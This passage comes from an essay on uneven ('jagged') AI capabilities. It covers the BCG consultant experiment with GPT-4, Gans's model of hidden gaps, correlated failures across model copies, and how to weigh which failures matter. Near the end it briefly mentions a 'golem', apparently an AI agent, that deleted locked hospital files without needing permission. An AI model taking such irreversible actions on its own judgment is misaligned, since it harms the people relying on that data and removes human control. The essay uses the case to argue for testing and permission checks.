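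Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns of mistakes were about equally easy to notice. People might not mind strange weaknesses if they can learn where those weaknesses are, just as they don't mind that a calculator can't write. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), strangeness mattered, but less than the mistake itself. Raters took off about 30 points when an AI system missed a person, and about 12 more if the person was easy to see.

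But people expect different things from an AI than from a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had people answer trivia questions in four subjects and estimate a partner's score. Without feedback, they expected a human partner to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI partner to beat them by 3. They also expected the AI partner's scores to vary less between types of question. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) similarly found that users carry their expectations of an AI agent from one task to the next. People may therefore expect an AI's abilities to be more even than a person's, which would make its gaps especially surprising.

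### Consultants with GPT-4

Misjudging where an AI system fails can make skilled people worse at their own jobs. The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment with 758 members of the Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. One group worked without AI, another could use GPT-4, and a third could use GPT-4 and received an introduction to writing good prompts.

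About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks in developing and selling a new shoe. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 did them well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 percent more tasks than those without it and worked 25.1 percent faster, and graders rated their answers about 32 percent higher. Students of footwear and product design, who graded the first set of ideas for creativity, found a smaller advantage of 12 to 14 percent.

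The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

| | Correct recommendation | Coherence of the argument, out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| With GPT-4 and the introduction | 60% | 7.3 |

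On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct recommendations by 19 percentage points. Harvard Business School attributes the drop to over-reliance: GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the crucial detail in the interviews, and consultants accepted its wrong conclusion. Their wrong recommendations were also more coherent than wrong ones written without AI, so a manager who judged the work by how well it was argued would have been misled too. The introduction to prompting may have lowered accuracy further, but the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance.

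Because the researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would struggle without guidance, the 19-point fall doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The experiment is now better evidence of how people use AI than of what AI can do.

In more recent experiments, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 participants puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong, along with a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that consulting the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong.

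If those figures held generally, consulting a chatbot would improve average accuracy whenever it was right more than 37.5 percent of the time, since 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. By that measure, almost any current model would be worth consulting. But a doctor whose average accuracy rose slightly might still do more harm if the few extra mistakes were dangerous and hard to notice.

### Gaps that nobody can see

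*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains how good average performance can mislead users. Gans represents tasks as points along a line. The AI has the right answer at some points and estimates the answers between them. Its errors are therefore largest in the middle of wide gaps, and users cannot see where the gaps are.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the span under their feet averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

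The value of relying on AI for one task, compared with not using it, is

value = 1 − error / q

where q is large if mistakes are cheap or easy to check, and small if they are costly. The average error within a span is one sixth of its length. If q is 1, the average value per task is as follows:

| | Value per task |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate based on the 5-metre average | 1 − 5/6 = +0.17 |
| Relying on AI everywhere | 1 − 6.8/6 = −0.13 |
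| Relying on AI only on short spans | 0.2 × (1 − 2/6) = +0.13 |

The same AI system can harm a user who can't see the gaps and help one who can. In this example, doubling the number of pylons would halve every span and make the system worth using everywhere. But the long spans would still be four times as long as the short ones, so users would still find some tasks far riskier than others. Gans thinks this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

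The difference between 5 and 6.8 metres is less relevant to benchmarks than it seems, because it comes from averaging over spans, and a benchmark averages over questions. If those questions were a random sample of users' tasks, the benchmark would give the correct average. Users' tasks may also fall into gaps less often than Gans assumes, because developers have good reason to train models on what people ask most.

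His point about hidden gaps does not depend on that difference. Suppose two models each answer 95 percent of questions correctly. One fails only on questions that involve dates, while the other fails unpredictably. A user who knows this can avoid nearly all of the first model's mistakes, but has to check everything the second produces. The first model loses this advantage if nobody has discovered its problem with dates. Low stated confidence could alert users to a gap, but a model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy. Gans adds that users learn slowly from experience when tasks differ in many ways.

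### Institutions built for human error

Coey worries that AI systems might be uneven in an "alien way" that existing institutions cannot handle. He doesn't develop the argument, but examinations, licences and supervision all depend on assumptions about how people fail.

Examiners and supervisors judge people's abilities from a small sample of their work. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour. She doesn't check whether he can tell a lorry from a bridge, because anyone who can join a motorway safely can do that. A licensed doctor can treat conditions that never came up in her exams. Supervisors watch beginners closely, then relax once the beginners have handled some difficult cases. They also look for warning signs such as hesitation or a muddled report. These methods could fail with an AI system that handles difficult cases, fails on easy ones and writes clear reports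 about both.

But people have hidden gaps in their abilities too, and institutions have learned to look for some of them. After a train crash at Lagerlunda in Sweden in 1875, the physiologist Frithiof Holmgren argued that colour-blind railwaymen could misread signals. He tested railwaymen by having them match pieces of coloured wool, and railways in other countries adopted similar tests. Historians have since questioned whether colour blindness caused that crash, but the danger was real, because a train driver could be excellent in every other respect and not know that he confused red with green.

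The railways could deal with colour blindness because it was one stable weakness with a simple test. An AI system may have many unknown weaknesses, and a new version may have different ones. Engineers who certify aircraft parts have a similar problem. They cannot infer how a bolt will behave in the cold from how well it holds at room temperature, so they test it in the cold. Regulators could similarly test an AI system on the easy parts of a job as well as the hard ones, and repeat the tests for each new version.

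Institutions also benefit when different people make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 clerks each have a 1 percent chance of misreading a new form, independently of one another. About ten will misread it, and almost certainly no more than 30 will. If the clerks are replaced with 1,000 copies of one model that all respond in the same way, there is a 99 percent chance that none of them misread the form and a 1 percent chance that all of them do. The average is still ten, but an office that can cope with ten mistakes may not be able to cope with 1,000.

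A second opinion from a copy of the same AI system loses its value for the same reason. If two independent reviewers each overlook 10 percent of mistakes, together they will miss only 1 percent, but two copies that overlook the same mistakes will still miss 10 percent.

Ordinary software already fails like this. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Language models vary more, since copies of one model can answer the same question differently. But 33 of the models Wunderlich tested got the car-wash question wrong every time, so some failures are likely to affect nearly every copy of a model. People share errors too, as the Harvard doctors did when they misjudged the meaning of a positive test.

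### Which failures matter

How absurd a mistake looks says little about how much harm it will do. A better guide is

expected harm = uses × failure rate × share not caught in time × harm per failure

Compare two failures, with invented figures:

| | Advice to walk to the car wash | Wrong unit in a drug dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 50% | 0.01% |
| Not caught in time | 1% | 50% |
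| Result | 5,000 wasted walks | 50 patients who receive the wrong dose |

The car-wash mistake is 5,000 times as common as the dosing mistake, but hardly anyone would worry about it more. Nearly everybody notices it before setting out, and the rest lose a few minutes. The dosing mistake looks like an ordinary slip, which is one reason a busy nurse might miss it.

The same weakness can be harmless in one job and alarming in another. It hardly matters if a chatbot miscounts coffee mugs. But nurses count the sponges used in an operation to make sure none is left inside the patient, and neither a vision system nor a person should replace them if it would count sponges as badly as some models count mugs. The risk to the patient would be the same whether the system differed from people in degree or in kind.

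A failure should cause more alarm when the system can act on its mistake before anyone sees it, especially if nobody can undo the result. The golem's failure to see why the files were locked would have mattered much less if it had needed permission to delete them, or if the hospital had kept a backup. A failure that many copies of a system share is also worse than you would expect from its average rate, because the damage may come all at once.

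Finally, a failure that surprises the people who tested a system shows they were wrong about at least one of its abilities. They should ask what else they inferred without testing. If AI systems differ from people in kind, such surprises will be more common, and developers will need to test more of the easy tasks they would take for granted in a person. A surprising failure in a harmless task is a reason to test related tasks. If the system is already used for a related task in which a mistake could kill someone, its operator should suspend that use until the tests are complete.
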